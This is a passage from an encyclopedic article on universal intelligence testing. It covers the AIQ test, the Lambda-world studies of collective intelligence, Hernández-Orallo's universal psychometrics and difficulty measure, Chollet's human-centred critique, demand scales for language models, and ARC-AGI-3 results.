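Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original Legg–Hutter measure. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses random programs written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions, to which they added a ninth for random output. Shorter programs are more likely to be drawn, so the score needs no extra weighting and is the agent's average reward over the sample.

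They tested only software. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order:

1. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI
2. HLQ(λ), a form of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate
3. Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that also updates its estimates for earlier actions
4. Q(0), basic Q-learning
5. Freq, which mostly repeats the action with the best average reward so far
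6. Random

MC-AIXI learned more slowly and lost its lead in shorter episodes, but the other agents ranked in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning raised its score. The results were similar when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols BF could use.

This is better evidence for AIQ than the Lambda trials provided for their prototype, since a program that plans further ahead should score higher on a test of intelligence. But ranking related programs is easier than comparing a program with a person, which Legg and Veness did not attempt. They found many environments from programs of about 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible", so people might well have done badly on AIQ too.

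### Later uses

The team's anYnt project ended in December 2011. None of the papers listed on its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page is described as a trial of the adaptive algorithm. In 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues confirmed that their prototype was not an anytime test and wrote that new versions were in development.

Nader Chmait, at Monash University with Dowe, later used the Lambda worlds to study groups. *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) followed a report titled *Measuring Universal Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems Using the Anytime Intelligence Test*. In it, the researchers moved Good and Evil to a grid whose opposite edges connect. Agents could see only the neighbouring cells. They earned 1 for sharing a cell with Good and 1/2 for being next to it, and lost the same amounts for Evil.

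Each experiment had 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, so this version did not adapt either. The table gives the average reward per agent for single agents and for groups of ten. "Local search" agents move to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward.

| Agent or group | 10 × 10 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Local search, alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Local search, group pooling what it sees | 0.38 | 0.21 |
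| Local search, group imitating an oracle | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, alone | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Q-learning, group sharing one table | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Oracle | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Pooling observations helped little on the small grid but multiplied the score by five on the large one, where a single agent rarely finds Good. Imitation worked best on the small grid, where the others could easily find the oracle. Chmait and colleagues treated the test as a measure of performance on search, compression and pattern-finding problems, without assuming that the scores measured general intelligence. Chmait's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2017), extended the work to groups of humans, animals and machines.

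All these trials predate language-model agents, and their scores are weak evidence of how such agents would do in Lambda worlds. For instance, a model that can keep a record of past moves would not share the weakness of Q-learning's table. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2013 that a full test covering every possible natural and artificial agent in a reasonable time was "just a theoretical idea", although universal tests for narrower settings might still be feasible.

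## Universal psychometrics and The Measure of All Minds

In the 2011 trial, people scored no better than Q-learning. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2013 that the prototype could still count as a universal test, because people and programs had done exactly the same exercises, but that it did not measure intelligence properly. They therefore separated two questions that the trial had mixed together: how an examiner can give one task to very different agents, and which tasks reveal intelligence. These questions grew into a proposed field, universal psychometrics, and a book, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017).

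### One task, many interfaces

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as a single task with an unlimited number of interfaces. The examiner first defines the task in the abstract, as information to process and a rule for scoring, and then looks for a way to present it to each agent. A Lambda world, for example, can appear as a string of characters or as coloured squares with symbols. Both contain the same information, and a computer can easily convert one into the other, but people would do much better with the squares.

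A bad interface can hide intelligence completely. People thought Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley, a Canadian patient, also seemed vegetative until brain scans showed he could answer yes-or-no questions through mental imagery.

A fair interface must neither add nor hide information about the task, and it must do only a little computation. Information is preserved if the task's signals map one-to-one to what the agent sees, since each can then be recovered from the other. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that this is not enough, because the mapping may itself take computation. Suppose the task is to decipher a coded message. An interface that displays the deciphered text pairs each coded message with exactly one plain one, yet it does the whole task for the agent. An interface that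 encrypts an easy puzzle is also one-to-one, but it makes the puzzle almost impossible. The definition does not give an exact limit on how much computation the interface may do.

### Searching for the right interface

A test's interface includes its timing. The 2010 test adjusts how long an agent has to act, but an examiner also has to decide how long information stays visible. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of nine numerals after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to catch even one in that time. Resolution also matters, because dolphins use whistles to communicate and clicks to locate objects, and an examiner who listens at the wrong resolution could miss either.

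Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call a choice of timing and resolution a configuration, and define the universal score as the agent's best result over all of them:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim (τ → ∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Here π is the agent, M is the set of tasks, θ is one configuration from the set Θ, τ is the length of the test, and Υ is the score on any ordinary test. In practice, the examiner records the results and uses them to choose what to try next. The examiner can switch to an easier task or change the configuration after a poor result, while it makes sense to keep the configuration and try something harder after a good one.

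No examiner can try every configuration, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect such a test to underestimate intelligence, as psychologists for many years underestimated the intelligence of other animals. They also warn that a long search for the right configuration could train the agent. Luck can also distort the results of any finite test. If a random agent's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.15, its best score in 20 configurations would average about 0.28, although its true score is 0. To avoid this error, the examiner would have to choose a configuration and then test the agent in it again.

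The search gets harder as the examiner knows less. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish five levels:

| Level | Timing and resolution | Communication channel | Reward system | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | known | known | known | known |
| 2 | unknown | known | known | known |
| 3 | unknown | unknown | known | known |
| 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown | known |
| 5 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

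At level 3, the examiner can start with tasks so easy that the agent may solve them by accident, and reward it until it pays attention. At level 4, the examiner first has to infer what the agent wants from its habits, much as children do when they play with insects. Level 5 resembles the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where a very regular signal may be a pulsar and a very irregular one may be noise. The intelligence might also belong to a swarm rather than to any of its members. The 2010 test falls between levels 1 and 2, since it adjusts the time allowed but assumes everything else is known.

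### The machine kingdom

In *Universal psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014) set out to measure cognitive abilities in what they called the machine kingdom, meaning all interactive systems, natural or artificial, including groups and hybrids such as a person with a computer. Hernández-Orallo (2017) expanded the programme into a 568-page book, *The Measure of All Minds*. One of its eighteen chapters covers universal tests, the subject of the 2010 paper. Others cover difficulty, general intelligence, development, social skills and collectives.

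Human psychometrics depends on a population of test-takers. A question is considered hard if few people answer it correctly, and questions are considered to measure the same ability if people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. This works because the human population changes slowly, but machines have no natural population. Anyone could add a million copies of a program that solves one question and fails all the rest, which would make that question look easy and change the correlations between questions. Hernández-Orallo therefore wanted to derive difficulty from the task itself, as the C-test had done for letter series.

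### Difficulty as the effort of finding a solution

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Hernández-Orallo defines a task's difficulty by the cheapest policy that performs acceptably in it:

difficulty(μ) = the minimum, over all acceptable policies π, of [length of π in bits + log₂(steps π takes in μ)]

This measure of difficulty applies Kt to the solution instead of the environment. The formula comes from Levin's search method, which tries all possible programs and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The search takes roughly 2^L × S steps to find a policy of L bits that runs for S steps. The logarithm of that number is L + log₂(S), so difficulty is the logarithm of the work needed to find a solution from scratch.

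Consider a game of 16 rounds with two buttons. In each round one button, chosen at random, lights up, and pressing it earns 1. Suppose the two simplest policies have these costs:

| Policy | Length | Total steps | Average reward | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 4 bits | 16 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Press the lit button | 10 bits | 64 | 1 | 16 |

If an acceptable policy must average at least 0.9, the difficulty is 16, and finding a solution takes about 2^16 = 65,536 steps. If the threshold is 0.5, the difficulty drops to 8 and the search takes about 256 steps. A complicated moving background could add hundreds of bits to the environment's complexity without changing either figure, because neither policy uses it. Conversely, an environment that multiplies two large primes and rewards the agent for finding them is simple, because a short program can implement it, but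 every known policy for it is slow.

The result still depends on the language the policies are written in, so the choice of reference machine matters here too. The definition also assumes that the agent starts with no prior knowledge. People who have used illuminated buttons all their lives do not search through 65,536 steps, and a task that is easy for them may be hard for an agent with different experience.

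### Abilities and a universal general factor

In this approach, an ability is performance on a chosen set of tasks. The set may be narrow, such as adding numbers, or broad, such as inductive reasoning, and the difficulty scale shows how far an agent gets within it. Defining the set does not require a population.

A general factor is harder to extend from humans to all agents. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, *g*. Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal *g* is theoretically possible. It cannot hold for every collection of agents, since one could assemble specialists that are each good at one thing and bad at everything else. But it might hold among agents above some level of intelligence. One reason is that doing well on many hard tasks would take an enormous number of tricks if each task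 needed its own, so an agent could manage it more easily with a single method for learning.

In people, the correlations between abilities seem to weaken at high levels of intelligence, a pattern known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo conjectures that among minds in general, the correlations get stronger as intelligence rises, according to Bayesian Investor's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a blog review of his book.

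He later defined generality for a single agent. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues call an agent general if it solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it. Suppose two agents each solve half of a test with ten difficulty levels. One solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above, while the other solves half the tasks at every level. The first is far more general. In their data on people, other animals and AI systems, they rarely saw generality decline in highly capable groups, which fits the conjecture better than it fits Spearman's law.

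### Reviews of the book

The book won the Association of American Publishers' 2018 PROSE Award for computing and information sciences. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, called it a step towards "a less human-centred understanding of intelligence". Douglas Detterman, who had argued that machines should take human IQ tests, called it a "necessary first step" in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence. Cambridge University Press selected both reviews for publicity, along with others, including one by Dowe.

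Bayesian Investor was more critical. The reviewer compared the book's best parts to Judea Pearl's *Causality*, but found the book sometimes poorly focused and further than Pearl's from achieving its aims. For nearly 200 pages, the reviewer wondered whether to finish it. The C-test then looked to the reviewer like a real advance on IQ tests, until Hernández-Orallo explained that the 960-line program could do as well as people on that kind of problem.

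The review also discusses whether an AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more intelligent. When difficulty is measured by search, each extra unit doubles the work, so steady gains require exponentially growing resources. Bayesian Investor thought this made a sudden jump somewhat less likely unless there was a large stock of unused computing power, but considered the argument too narrow to settle the question. A small gain in measured intelligence might still bring a large gain in what an agent can accomplish.

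### Chollet's case for a human-centred test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects the goal of a universal test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because programmers can build it in or produce it with unlimited training data. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. A system scores higher if it handles tasks further from what it already knows, and lower if it needs more built-in knowledge or practice to do so.

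The range of tasks is essential to the definition. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so an agent can only be general relative to some range. Chollet argues that this applies to people too. They are good at finding short routes through a set of points but bad at finding long ones, although the two problems are mathematically similar. Human intelligence looks general because people judge it by the problems they face.

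Chollet compares this to physical fitness. People who run well often do well at other sports, so we can speak of general fitness. But nobody would use that scale to compare a person with a fish, and even a very fit person cannot adapt to life underwater. He concludes that a test should openly take human abilities as its reference point, state what knowledge it assumes, and limit that knowledge to what people have from early in life, such as an understanding of objects, numbers and simple geometry. Comparing a program with a person is then fair because both start from similar knowledge.

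One universalist reply is that the theorems assume equal weights, which neither the universal distribution nor the real world assigns. This avoids the theorems, but the weights still need to be justified, which is hard because they depend on the reference machine. A better reply is to fix the difficulty of the tasks and count how many kinds of task an agent can handle at that level. Weights then matter less, although the examiner must still decide what counts as a different kind of task.

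The universalists' best case comes from agents that are not at all like people. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games* asks how one could measure both human children and adult dogs "without using our own species as a baseline". A human-centred test would instead measure how human a dog's abilities are. Chollet seems right that every score presupposes a range of tasks, and universalists largely concede this by defining abilities as sets of tasks, but this doesn't mean the range must be human. A human range makes sense for someone who wants machines that can do what people do, but much less sense for someone who studies octopuses.

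### Demand scales for language models

Hernández-Orallo's group has since applied parts of the programme to language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) rates 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without demanding more ability. For example, a question with ten easy sums is harder than a question with one, because a single slip makes the whole answer wrong.

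Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The researchers wrote a description of every level with three sample questions, and the language model GPT-4o used these to make all 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate it using only questions on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of natural science, this leaves about 3,800 questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions many times in this set would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its estimated ability unchanged.

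Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. The ratings also exposed faults in the benchmarks. For example, one civil service exam that supposedly measures logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on almost every other scale.

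Zhou and colleagues then trained simple programs to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared these programs with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5.

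| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings help most on the least familiar questions, which is some evidence that the scales capture real features of the tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. Predictions were weaker for reasoning models on new benchmarks, where the figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710.

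The study keeps the idea that difficulty depends on the task, not on who takes the test. A model's score does not change when other models join the comparison. Unlike the 2010 score, it also directly reflects the level the model reaches on each scale.

The test drops most of the rest of the 2010 design. It uses descriptions in ordinary language instead of Kolmogorov complexity, and its questions are fixed texts with no rewards and almost no interaction. It does not adapt to the agent, and only language models took it. The scales draw on human psychology, and the unit of volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. This reliance on human reference points arguably brings the test closer to Chollet's approach.

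The scales have no upper limit, but the supply of hard questions is limited. The best models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the data could not show where those models would start to fail. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model fails at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight. An ability score above 5 is therefore partly extrapolated. They propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, also anticipates scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

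### ARC-AGI-3 and the return of the interface

Chollet's approach led to the ARC-AGI series of tests. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is closer in form to the anytime test than the demand scales are. It puts the agent in a series of unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goal, so the agent has to explore, as people did in the Lambda worlds. But people designed the games and set their difficulty by testing them on people.

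Faisal, in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from December 2026:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Both columns use the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

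Under Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's definition, the best configuration counts, so GPT-6.2 Astra would score 100% if the adapter belongs to the interface. If the adapter's memory is instead part of the agent, the two columns measure different agents, and both scores are correct. The 2013 definition does not specify where an agent ends and its interface begins. This ambiguity was easy to ignore when the test subject was a person at a screen, but here it changes the score by 30 points.

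A test that uses people as its reference point also can't measure further progress once machines surpass them. ARC Prize reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will require new ideas as well as the use of known ones.
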